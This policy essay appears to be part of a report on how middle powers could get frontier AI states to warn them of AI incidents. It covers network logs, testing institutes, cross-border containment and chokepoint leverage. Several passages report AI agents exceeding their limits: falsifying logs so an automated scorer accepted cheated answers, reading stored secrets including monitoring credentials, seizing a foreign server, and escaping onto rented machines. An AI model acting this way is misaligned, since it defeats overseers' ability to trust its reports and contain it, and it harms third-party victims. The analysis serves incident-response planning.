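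Outside records are especially useful because the developer can't always trust its own. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that analysed the July attack at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents had falsified their logs so that an automated scorer would accept answers obtained by cheating. According to Axios, agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A log on a hospital server in another country would be much harder for such agents to rewrite, unless they had also gained full control of that server, as agents did with at least one Hugging Face machine.

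The US government might want foreign network data because no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report incidents to it. Germany or Japan, for example, could tell it about an escaped agent that an American company had not disclosed. In a fair trade, the foreign government would report any American agents it found in its networks, and the US government would warn it when such agents might be heading there.

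The value of this offer depends on what American companies can already see. In July, OpenAI turned to CrowdStrike, an American security company that monitors customers' computers in many countries. The agents had reached Hugging Face, which is based in New York, through a customer of Modal, an American cloud company. They also used accounts at four outside services and public websites, such as sites for pasting code and taking screenshots. OpenAI and its advisers reconstructed the attack without any known help from a foreign government's records.

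Non-frontier states could add most by sharing data that American companies rarely see, such as data from government networks that run on their own equipment, telephone and internet companies, national domain registries, and websites too small to pay for an American security service. The German wiki that OpenAI agents used in the spring was one such website. But many ministries and hospitals delete their logs after a few weeks to save money, so governments can't share older records from them. Keeping the logs for six months would cost little compared with most offers that governments discuss.

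Data could be worth more to Chinese developers than to American ones. Several Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and Lee and Hedlin point out that a developer then sees much less of how people use or misuse its model. A French or Indonesian victim of an agent built on a Chinese model might hold the only records of what the agent did. This also weakens the trade, because a developer that can't see an incident can't warn anyone about it. China could offer only what its intelligence services or its own victims had found.

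### Can a victim threaten to keep its logs?

A government could send a frontier state a daily list of suspicious addresses, stolen credentials and malware samples, and suspend it after discovering that the frontier state had concealed an incident. The government would lose little protection unless the frontier state was sending back something equally useful. Logs of an attack in progress are harder to withhold, because a victim will give them to anyone who can help.

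Even then, the threat is modest. With the same invented values, a data feed worth 2 to the frontier state raises B from 8 to 10. If p is 0.3, this adds only 0.6 to the left side of the condition. If the government instead used the data to raise p to 0.5, with B still at 8, the left side would rise by 2.4. With these numbers, telemetry is worth four times as much for detecting incidents as for trading. The comparison would change if Washington valued the feed more, but no public evidence shows that it values any country's network data that highly.

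A government could also ask for help in return for data instead of waiting for a warning. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave it access to a programme for trusted security teams. A national response team that supplied good data could ask for the same access before the next incident, so that it could investigate without waiting for US officials.

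### What Britain's testers contribute

Britain's AI Security Institute offers skill in testing models rather than raw data. It tests how well a model can attack a simulated computer network over many steps, and OpenAI cited its results for GPT-5.6 Sol when explaining the July attack. The institute also used simulated attacks to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. Its published chart compares the leading commercial models with recent models whose weights anyone can download.

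The US government has reason to want this help, because its testing centre has much less money. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release, though companies can decline. Lee and Hedlin question whether any American government body would have enough computing power to run its own tests. China has no central testing body, so it might benefit even more. But American companies would probably not show their unreleased models to an institute that also worked for the Chinese government.

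Testing a model before release gives Britain a capability warning without anyone in Washington having to decide to pass it on. This depends on developers continuing to provide access voluntarily. Britain could strengthen the arrangement by asking for a clause in its testing agreements requiring developers to tell the institute within two days if a model the institute had tested, or a closely related one, got out of control.

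The words "close relative" would matter because the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Pre-release tests would not cover such a prototype, so an institute that wants warnings about the most dangerous systems has to negotiate access to the ones laboratories use internally.

The test results might also help trace an attack to a particular model. The institute has records of how particular models behave during long simulated attacks, and these could be compared with a victim's log of the intruder's behaviour. On 16 July Hugging Face had a very detailed log of the intrusion but did not know which model was responsible. A comparison might have shown that the intruder acted like one of OpenAI's models. However, no public account describes anyone trying this in a real case, and an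 unreleased prototype might not resemble any model the institute had tested.

As with dangerous findings, Britain could hardly withhold this skill to punish a late warning. The institute has released its testing software for anyone to use, and refusing to test the next American model would hurt Britain first, by losing it an early look at the model. The institute's work therefore mainly gives developers and American officials a reason to keep talking to Britain.

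### Privacy law

Logs contain personal data. They can show which patient opened which record, and the EU's highest court has held that even an internet address can count as personal data. European law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, so it doesn't forbid sharing logs about an attack. But a government must send only the data needed for that purpose, and it must meet further conditions to send data outside the EU.

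The finance agreement shows that an exchange can have safeguards and still be useful. Europol took two days on average to check each monthly request, and the overseers verified every search within one working day. Both checks would be too slow for an agent that gets through a network overnight. An AI agreement could specify in advance which categories of data can be shared, for example credentials, addresses and malware samples but not the contents of files. Officials could then release data in those categories at once, and an overseer could check it afterwards. The European Parliament's first refusal also shows that a deal may fail if lawmakers see it only at the end.

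Decoy servers would avoid much of the privacy problem. A government can set up a server that looks like a hospital database and fill it with invented records. Nobody has a good reason to log in, so almost every visitor is suspicious, and the logs contain no real patient data. Decoys are also cheap, so they are one of the few forms of detection a poor country could afford.

### Errors and false alarms

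Even with Sweden's excellent instruments, suspicion at first fell wrongly on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is (Jensen and Lindhe, *Monitoring the fallout*). Two years later, a rumour of another Soviet accident put Swedish monitoring stations on alert and briefly pushed up the dollar, and Moscow promptly denied it (Los Angeles Times, *Radiation Rumors Alarm West Europe*). This denial was true, but after 1986 few people in Europe had reason to believe it, partly because Moscow had issued false denials before.

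Errors will be more common in tracing AI agents than in tracing radioactive particles, because agents can try to mislead investigators. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in the intruder's log. A criminal can rent an American model or run a downloaded Chinese one, so investigators may identify the model correctly and still blame the wrong culprit. If a non-frontier state wrongly accuses an American laboratory in public, officials in Washington will take its next report less seriously. It would do better to send its evidence privately to the developer first and ask the developer to check its own records, allowing perhaps two days before telling anyone else.

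Partners also need to tell each other which data was useful, because a supplier that gets no feedback can't improve. The US Treasury had a minor complaint about missing feedback. The finance leads still arrived on paper in 2022, for security reasons, which slowed the European analysts who used them. Security teams would need lists of addresses and credentials in a form their software can read immediately.

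### The risk of being spied on

A state that shares its network logs lets the recipient see which software a ministry runs, which flaws it hasn't patched and when its staff are at work. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would find this useful. Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 gave even close allies of the United States a reason to be careful. The logs' security would also depend on the frontier state's defences, since agents that can read a laboratory's stored secrets might also read logs that a foreign government had sent there.

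Hugging Face limited this danger by analysing its logs on its own machines, so that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company. Governments could similarly search their own logs instead of sharing them. A developer would send out a list of the credentials and addresses that its agents had used during a suspicious test. Each participating country would check the list against its own records and reply only if it found a match. The developer could use standard techniques to scramble the list so that a country could recognise an entry only if it already had that entry in its records.

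Any such question also reveals that the developer suspects something, as OpenAI's request to Hugging Face did on 20 July, so a company that wanted to hide an incident would avoid asking. The developer could instead send a list after every large test, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Sending the list would then not reveal a suspicion, and a country that found a match would be warned without anyone having to decide to warn it.

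## Would help with containment bring warnings?

Containment means stopping an AI system, or the damage it has caused, from spreading. A frontier AI state can do much of this at home, but it has no authority over a server in Frankfurt, a bank account in Mumbai or a hospital network in Lisbon. The governments and companies that do can offer help it may urgently need. They can't start until someone tells them where the problem is, so a request for help is already a small warning, as OpenAI's request to Hugging Face in July was.

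### What a developer can stop by itself

How much foreign help a developer needs to contain an agent depends mainly on where the model runs. Many agents consist of a small program on a rented server that sends requests to a model on the developer's own computers. The developer can stop such an agent anywhere in the world by cutting off its access to the model. The agent can then no longer plan anything new, though the rented server may still hold stolen files, evidence and ordinary programs that keep running.

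Foreign help is essential when a copy of the model itself runs abroad, either because someone stole the weights or because the developer published them. The Chinese laboratories that publish their weights cannot turn off a copy downloaded to a server in Warsaw.

Other things an agent might use are subject to different countries' laws. An American company runs the registry for .com addresses, so an American court can order the seizure of a .com domain wherever its owner lives, while registries in Germany and India run .de and .in. The largest card networks are American, but local courts control local bank accounts. The American and Chinese governments have the least control over the systems an agent attacks, because neither can patch a Portuguese hospital's software or disconnect its network.

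### Three routes to a foreign server

The formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to use its legal powers, for example to search a server. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), a review of how members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime help each other, found that measures needing a court order require such a request. Replies took 6 to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary of the review by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. Police contacted each other informally 10 to 50 times as often, and investigators often dropped cases instead of waiting.

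Those figures are old, but prosecutors and judges still complain about delays. In Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 73% of judicial respondents in the EU named slowness as a main problem in requesting electronic evidence from non-EU countries, and 38% named late replies in urgent cases. Only 63 people answered, so the percentages are rough.

The convention's network of contact points is much faster. Each member must have a contact point available at all hours for tasks such as giving technical advice and preserving data, as Eurojust's *24/7 points of contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* explains. In February 2024 the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that runs the network, sent the contact points a message to test how quickly they would reply.

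| Time since the message | Countries that had replied |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 |
| 1 hour | 38 |
| 12 hours | 60 |
| 24 hours | 62 |
| 30 hours | 68 (all) |

Answering a test is easier than getting a judge to sign an order. The network exists to collect evidence of crimes, and its list of tasks doesn't require contact points to shut down machines. According to an older Council of Europe paper, most of the contact points' provisional measures must be followed by a formal request. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) reports that of the 81 members with contact points in November 2025, 68 had one in the police and only three had one in a cybersecurity body. Police know how to secure a disk for a trial, but they may not know which power companies run the software that an AI agent is attacking.

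The third route is to ask the company that owns the server. European police already prefer this route for obtaining data. In a Europol and Eurojust survey, 57% of officers said they used direct requests to companies more than any other type, and companies granted 76% of such requests in a 2024 sample. But 82% of the requests in that sample went to Google and Meta, which have large teams to answer them. A small hosting company may have only one technician on duty at night. According to PILON's *Working with Service Providers*, a guide for Pacific island prosecutors, a company should act straight away when police ask it to preserve data, but it usually takes one or two business days to acknowledge the request.

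Two newer sets of rules will speed up part of this work. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order data directly from a company in another (DCU's *The e-Evidence Package*). The company has 10 days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and authorities can have evidence preserved for 60 days (SigmaLive's *EU rules on electronic evidence in criminal investigations take effect*). American officials can't issue these orders, which can be used to get data but not to stop a machine.

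The other is a protocol to the Budapest Convention that provides for emergency assistance. Costa Rica, for instance, will accept emergency requests at its round-the-clock contact point, with a copy to its central authority (Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026)). The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and Costa Rica's, in April 2026, was the fourth (Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026)).

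The table below compares the routes for each step. Nobody publishes figures on how quickly hosting companies suspend accounts or isolate machines, so those entries are estimates.

| Step | Who can do it | Formal assistance | Contact point | Company acting voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | The company, or police with legal authority | Months | Often within a day | At once |
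| Suspend an account | The company, or an authority that can order it to | Months | No duty, but police can pass on the request | Minutes, once staff believe the request |
| Isolate a machine | The company, police with legal authority, or in some countries a cyber agency | Months | No duty, but police can pass on the request | Minutes to hours |
| Warn operators at risk | The national cyber response team | Unnecessary | Hours, if police forward the details | Its own customers only |

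### One weekend, three countries

Imagine that at 6 pm on a Friday in San Francisco, an American developer discovers a copy of its unreleased model running an agent on rented servers in Tokyo, Frankfurt and Mumbai. An American cloud company owns the Tokyo data centre, while the Frankfurt and Mumbai servers belong to a medium-sized German company and an Indian one. It is 10 am on Saturday in Tokyo, 3 am in Frankfurt and 6.30 am in Mumbai.

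**Hour 1.** The developer calls the American cloud company, whose security staff it already knows. They copy the Tokyo server's contents as evidence, suspend the account and disconnect the machine. The Japanese government has played no part and may not know that anything happened.

**Hours 1 to 4.** The developer emails the German hosting company's address for reporting abuse. The technician on duty can't tell whether the message is genuine, because a fraudster trying to take a competitor offline might write the same thing. The customer might also sue if the company disconnected the server by mistake. Meanwhile, the US contact point messages its German counterpart. If an officer there answers quickly, their call to the company may be enough to show that the request is real, and the company can disconnect the server voluntarily.

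**Hours 4 to 12.** If the company refuses, German police need legal authority. In an emergency, prosecutors and some police officers can order a seizure before a judge approves it, but only when they are investigating a suspected crime. That could prevent a seizure, because the Budapest Convention defines illegal access to a computer as intentional, and perhaps nobody intended the agent to break in. Germany's cybersecurity agency might be able to act more easily, because the EU's network security directive, NIS2, provides for national authorities to give larger cloud and data centre companies binding instructions to remedy an incident, even if nobody has committed a crime.

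**Hours 12 to 52.** India has not joined the Budapest Convention, so the convention gives American officials no contact point there. They could send a formal request under a separate treaty with India, but that would be far too slow. CERT-In, India's national cyber response team, has legal power to give directions to data centres, so one well-informed official there could have the Mumbai server isolated by morning. If the message waits in a general inbox until Monday morning, the agent runs for about 52 hours.

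Containment takes as long as the slowest country takes to act. In the 2024 test, 38 of 68 countries (56%) replied within an hour. If an incident involved three of the 68 picked at random, the chance that all three would reply within an hour would be about 0.56³, or 17%, and the chance that they would reply within 24 hours would be about 76%. For ten countries, the 24-hour figure falls to about 40%. A frontier state therefore gains more when a slow country speeds up than when a fast one does.

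The weekend's calls would also leave out many of the countries at risk. The developer has to contact the countries where the agent is running, but it can stop the agent without telling a fourth country whose hospitals the agent attacked from Frankfurt. German officials might learn about those hospitals from the preserved server and tell that country. Article 26 of the Budapest Convention lets a member forward information from its own investigations without a request, and ask the recipient to keep it confidential. In the Council of Europe review, Germany reported doing this daily and the United States "all the time", while France and Japan did so rarely or never. France did see a benefit in receiving lists of infected network addresses from other countries, because French police can then contact the internet companies, which tell their customers.

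### Who owns the computers?

Most AI computing power is in the two frontier states. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a June 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found about 75% of AI supercomputing power in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries. The count covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and large new data centres have opened or started construction since, so 10% is a rough figure.

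American companies own much of that remainder. There is no public count of how much, but Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies about 15%. If American companies owned 70% of AI computing outside the two frontier states, only about 3% of the world's total would be outside those states and not American-owned. The true share could easily be twice that, because cloud revenue is a poor measure of AI chips and ownership in Asia and the Gulf differs from ownership in Europe.

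Ownership matters because Washington can give orders directly to an American company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. A server that Microsoft owns in Ireland or Japan is subject to local law, but Microsoft can disconnect it without asking the local government. Beijing likewise has considerable power over Alibaba, which runs data centres in Singapore and Indonesia.

In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a very large AI campus that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. The American operators could stop a program there, while the Emirati government controls the site and its electricity. The government's help would be most useful if the operators had lost control of their own systems, or if the agent were on machines that G42 ran for itself.

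A country can matter for containment even if it has very little of the world's computing power. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and an agent that relies on a model elsewhere needs only an ordinary server. A non-frontier state can help most with locally owned hosting companies, such as OVHcloud in France or Hetzner in Germany, because neither the US nor the Chinese government can give them orders.

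### Would a host refuse to help?

Help with containment is valuable to a frontier state in a few situations, mainly when the agent is on locally owned machines or is attacking targets that only local officials can protect. Offering it could also bring a warning in time, since the frontier state's officials would want the help during the incident itself. The difficulty is again that a host might not withhold help if it got no warning. Germany, for example, would disconnect an agent that was attacking its hospitals whether or not Washington had warned it.

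Refusal is easier to believe if the agent is harming only other countries, but it would still be unattractive, because the host would be leaving a dangerous program on its own territory and victims elsewhere would blame the host. A government angry about an earlier cover-up might respond slowly, but it is unlikely to announce this in advance.

The host doesn't need to threaten anything, however, because a state that stays silent can't ask for help. The host can offer fast help, but only if arrangements are in place before the incident. In the earlier condition for warning, faster help increases A. With the values used before (p at 0.3, B at 8, L at 4 and C at 10), the state warns only if A is above 6.4. Suppose the frontier state loses 0.25 for each hour the agent stays loose. If a warning brings containment 8 hours sooner than silence would, A is only 2, so the state conceals the incident.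 If standing arrangements bring containment 26 hours sooner, A is 6.5, just enough for the state to warn.

Offering help with containment brings warnings only if the frontier state suffers while the agent is loose. If nearly all the damage falls on Germany and India, each hour saved matters little to Washington, and A stays small however quickly the hosts act. The developer may care more, since it could have to compensate victims or could lose the model's weights to whoever finds the server.

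Another limit, suggested by the incidents of 2026, is that an offer to help with containment gives frontier AI states a reason to warn only while there is something to contain. By the time OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach or of its part in the Hugging Face attack, the attacks had ended. For the same reason, the offer does little to encourage capability warnings.

A developer can also ask for help without giving much of a warning. Hosting companies receive abuse complaints every day, and one may suspend a server after being told only that a customer has broken its rules. The developer would then have help containing the AI, but the hosting company's government would not have learned of the incident.

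### What emergency plans ask of foreign governments

China has a detailed emergency system, but its plans for AI are mainly domestic. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases that China uses for earthquakes and epidemics: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

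*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) suggests measures for the most dangerous AI systems. In the early-warning phase, authorities and companies that rent out computing power would watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission. In the response phase, developers would restrict access to the dangerous model and report to regulators, the public or both, and computing companies could cut off the hardware it was using. The plan assigns no tasks to foreign governments. Chinese officials could follow it fully and contain an AI agent at home without contacting the Indonesian government, even if another copy was running in Indonesia.

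CNCERT, China's national cyber response team, belongs to an Asia-Pacific association of such teams, as do the teams of Japan and India. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties after Papua New Guinea joined (CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026)). China has signed a newer UN cybercrime convention that provides for a similar round-the-clock network, but that treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. For now, a non-frontier state that wanted to help contain a Chinese system would probably do best to start with its own response team's contacts at CNCERT.

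Western proposals involve other countries more, but say little about who would disconnect a server. Gomez and colleagues' test can flag an incident as needing international containment, but it doesn't specify who would carry it out. In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a plan for detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control. Zhang and colleagues describe the plan as focused on Western institutions.

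Chatham House's proposals come closest to what the Frankfurt case requires. It proposes that each government prepare emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance. Officials could then quickly demand data, impose temporary restrictions and contact other countries, subject to limits set by judges. These powers would let a German official isolate the server for a weekend without first establishing that someone had committed a crime. Chatham House also proposes that governments and companies practise together. Its proposal for teams of experts from allied countries is less useful here, because experts from London have no authority over a machine in Mumbai.

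### Arrangements to make beforehand

Joint police operations can take years to prepare. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took down Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. German investigators had been working on the case for more than two years. Two of Emotet's three main servers were in the Netherlands, so the United States could not have taken it down alone. According to Agence Europe's *European judicial cooperation Eurojust activity continues to grow in 2025*, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, ran 16 coordination centres in 2025 for simultaneous operations in several countries and supported 412 joint investigation teams. An escaped AI agent would leave no time to set up such a team, so governments would need one ready.

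A non-frontier state could prepare a fast lane for AI incidents with a few inexpensive measures:

- **A contact who can act.** The contact point should include someone from the cyber response team with authority to call hosting companies, as well as a police officer. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, 46% of judicial respondents had trouble working out how and where to send requests to foreign companies.
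- **A way to prove that a request is real.** Developers could register their security teams in advance, so that a technician in Frankfurt could check a message at 3 am.
- **Protection for the host company.** A law could shield a company from its customer's lawsuit if it suspends a server in good faith for up to 72 hours after a verified request.
- **A short power to isolate machines.** An official could order a disconnection immediately, and a judge would review it within a few days.
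- **A minimum content for requests.** Anyone using the fast lane would have to state that an AI system was involved, and list the addresses it had used and any targets it was known to have attacked.

The last item turns a request for help into a warning. A developer could still send an ordinary abuse complaint without explanation, but the complaint would wait in the ordinary queue. The host would offer faster help in exchange for information, and the offer would be credible without the host ever having to leave its own hospitals unprotected. The request should also go automatically to the host's cyber response team, which could warn operators at home and pass the list of targets to other countries.

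Most of these requests would come from developers, so the fast lane would produce more company notices than warnings between governments. A frontier government would use it mainly when a hosting company refused to cooperate, or when intelligence agencies had found the agent and the developer had not. The US government might also worry about letting foreign officials copy a server that holds an American model's weights. The two governments could agree in advance that the host would disconnect the server and seal its disk, and that nobody would examine the weights until both governments had decided who could be present.

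## Do the strategic costs outweigh anything these states can offer?

Sceptics doubt that faster help, market access or a promise of secrecy would persuade a frontier AI state to reveal a dangerous failure. They argue that the worst incidents involve the systems a government most wants to protect, that a frontier state can retaliate harder than the state pressuring it, and that a coalition of smaller states tends to break up when the frontier state threatens or rewards its members one by one.

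### The worst failures involve the most valuable systems

A government gives away little by admitting that an AI agent copied files from a foreign website, but far more by warning that a developer has lost control of an unreleased model that the armed forces plan to use. Because the model that failed is also the asset the government wants to protect, the warning would reveal the model's abilities and might invite sabotage.

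Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects superintelligence to make the United States economically dominant, and suggests the country might produce 99% of world GDP. Officials who believed even a small part of this extreme prediction would not risk their lead for easier access to a foreign market.

The condition for warning, A + p(B + L) > C, makes the problem clearer when applied to three incidents with invented values.

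| Incident | A | B | L | p | C | A + p(B + L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies files from a foreign website | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.6 | Warn |
| An agent running on a public model attacks foreign hospitals | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | Warn |
| A developer loses control of an unreleased model with military uses | 10 | 8 | 34 | 0.5 | 40 | 31 | Conceal |

B, the value of continuing benefits, is 8 in every row because easier market access doesn't become more valuable when an incident gets worse. C, the disclosure cost, does rise, and in the third row the state would warn only if B exceeded 26. L, the further loss from discovery, is also high in that row, because anyone who discovered the failure would probably learn some of the model's secrets.

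In practice B may be worth even less. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that when the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models in June, it was reacting to a domestic cybersecurity concern and didn't seriously consider the effects on allies. If officials in a hurry don't think about allies, an ally's offer can't influence them.

### What ASML gave the Netherlands

The best evidence on retaliation comes from a dispute over lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Nikon is its only competitor in an older type called DUV immersion. The Netherlands is therefore the middle power most likely to control a chokepoint, meaning a supply that others need and cannot soon replace.

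From 2022 to 2024, the US and Dutch governments negotiated over whether ASML could keep selling DUV immersion machines to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses these talks to test whether a chokepoint gives a middle power influence. Its author, Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks and sorted their answers into categories. The questions covered whether the Dutch would have acted as soon without American pressure, where Dutch influence came from, and why the US didn't use its strongest legal tool.

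That tool is the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology or software. ASML is very exposed to it. The company builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, for example, and relies on chips that American companies design.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, then asks allies to do the same |
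| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over some less advanced ASML machines |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences that had let ASML keep shipping some machines to China |
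| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts its own controls on the less advanced machines |
| December 2024 | The United States applies the foreign direct product rule |

The Dutch appear to have done well. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, which a senior US official called a "down payment" to win allies' support. ASML also gained time to sell to China, whose share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

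Dylan thinks these gains were smaller than they look. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to hurt Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. When the United States noticed how many machines ASML was shipping under the Dutch licences, it objected, and the Dutch revoked the licences.

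The former American officials said they had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner mainly because they valued alliances. Some had also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned a risk that the Dutch would retaliate, even though they recognised that ASML was a chokepoint.

From this, Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to have real leverage:

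- It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing that supply would cost the leading power more than withholding it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or in other areas, for long enough to matter.

The Netherlands meets the first condition but struggles to meet the other two. It could seriously harm the United States by stopping deliveries of EUV machines, but doing so would ruin ASML's business, and Washington could respond through finance or defence.

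The study rests on a few interviews about one dispute, and former officials may make their motives sound better than they were. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines, so the interviews can't show how Washington would have reacted to an explicit threat. States that want warnings have to get Washington to do something it would rather not do, which is usually harder than resisting an American demand, as the Dutch were trying to do.

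### The pressure on ASML in 2026

American pressure on the Netherlands has increased since then. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines for Chinese chipmakers. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would claim control over any machine with even one American component. That would cover nearly everything ASML builds, according to Casteels (2026) in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

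The Dutch sent a trade delegation to Washington, and in November their government formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the economic risks to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. In early December the Dutch parliament told Congress in a letter that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

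Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, are more hopeful. They argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's machines out of China. Casteels replies that the leverage isn't Europe's to use, because each EU country controls its own exports and Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. European buyers also accounted for less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025.

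ASML might have more influence over China, the other frontier state. China accounted for 70% of the company's sales of DUV immersion machines in 2024, so China has a lot to lose. In theory, the Dutch government could offer to let ASML keep servicing those machines in return for incident warnings. But the MATCH Act would take that decision away from the Dutch government, and even without the bill, Washington would object to any deal that made it easier for China to produce advanced chips.

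Energy might meet Dylan's conditions more easily. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that energy may be the strongest leverage middle powers have, and that by 2030 it could plausibly be the main limit on AI even in the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy data centres need. Cutting off a data centre's power over a late warning would still be drastic, because the host would lose the investment and scare off other developers.

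### Why coalitions break up

If one country's chokepoint gives it too little leverage, several countries could combine theirs. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes a coalition that would use pooled supplies to bargain for access to American models. The Netherlands would contribute lithography machines, South Korea memory chips, Japan chipmaking equipment, and Canada and Norway energy. Guywj admits that the United States might break up the coalition by targeting its members one at a time.

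Leicht describes how the United States could break up a coalition formed for a $500 billion project to build a frontier model elsewhere. Washington might offer Britain, for example, huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He thinks Japan and South Korea would be unreliable members too, because they need American security guarantees. The same inducements could break up a coalition that wanted warnings.

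The US government has already considered discouraging membership of rival groups. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. The draft says governments cannot belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Brookings says launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Those members have therefore lost their chance to make incident warnings a condition of joining. The draft was also broad enough to cover a coalition unconnected to China.

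A coalition that threatens to withhold supplies can be fragile. Suppose the threat works only if six countries all keep to it, and each has an 85% chance of resisting American pressure. If those chances are independent, the probability that all six hold out is only 38% (0.85⁶). The real figure could be lower, because one country's defection gives the others a reason to leave before they have to face the retaliation alone.

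### Leicht's case for resilience

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't steer the development of frontier AI and damage their own interests by trying. He thinks no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He also argues that attempts to constrain American companies from abroad make safety rules look like a European import, which makes them harder to pass in the United States.

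He would rather middle powers spend their money and influence on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and economic shocks whatever the frontier states do. He expects AI misuse to harm these countries early, because criminals see their wealthy populations as targets and their governments have been slower to prepare. Europe's rearmament is also an opportunity to fund defensive technology.

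Leicht has become more doubtful about using chokepoints as a weapon. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he called bottlenecks the most promising path for these countries. By June 2026 he considered chokepoints of limited use under normal conditions, though he told Reed (2026) in an interview that countries should still hold such positions because they create some mutual dependence. He also warns in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a country that shuts out American AI may bear the technology's risks without getting its benefits.

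Leicht makes a strong argument against trying to control what American and Chinese laboratories build, but it is weaker against asking them for warnings, because a warning leaves the laboratory free to continue. Resilience and warnings also work well together. A hospital with good defences can still use a list of stolen credentials, and one that patches quickly gets more from an early notice. But Leicht's advice has one clear advantage for a government with a limited budget, because better defences help even if no warning arrives.

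### A coalition that punishes

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed almost the opposite strategy. Under their plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of both world GDP and world population.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of those countries' AI services. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would increase to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together, under rules agreed in advance, so that the target couldn't single out one of them for retaliation.

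Leicht praises the plan's honesty about how much pressure a halt would require, but considers it politically impossible because its members would have no way to back out gradually and would gain a lot by defecting. The plan's supporters accept that Washington could press members separately, and have suggested heavy penalties for any that leave. They also acknowledge that economic isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was close.

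Other campaigners for a halt start with the frontier states. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Such a coalition would have far more power to enforce its rules, if the two rivals could agree on them.

The Conjecture and ControlAI plan could make incident warnings less likely. A frontier state would have a very strong reason to hide a dangerous model's escape if admitting it could lead to an embargo. A government in such a coalition would probably need to promise not to use incident warnings as evidence for sanctions, and its partners might not accept that.

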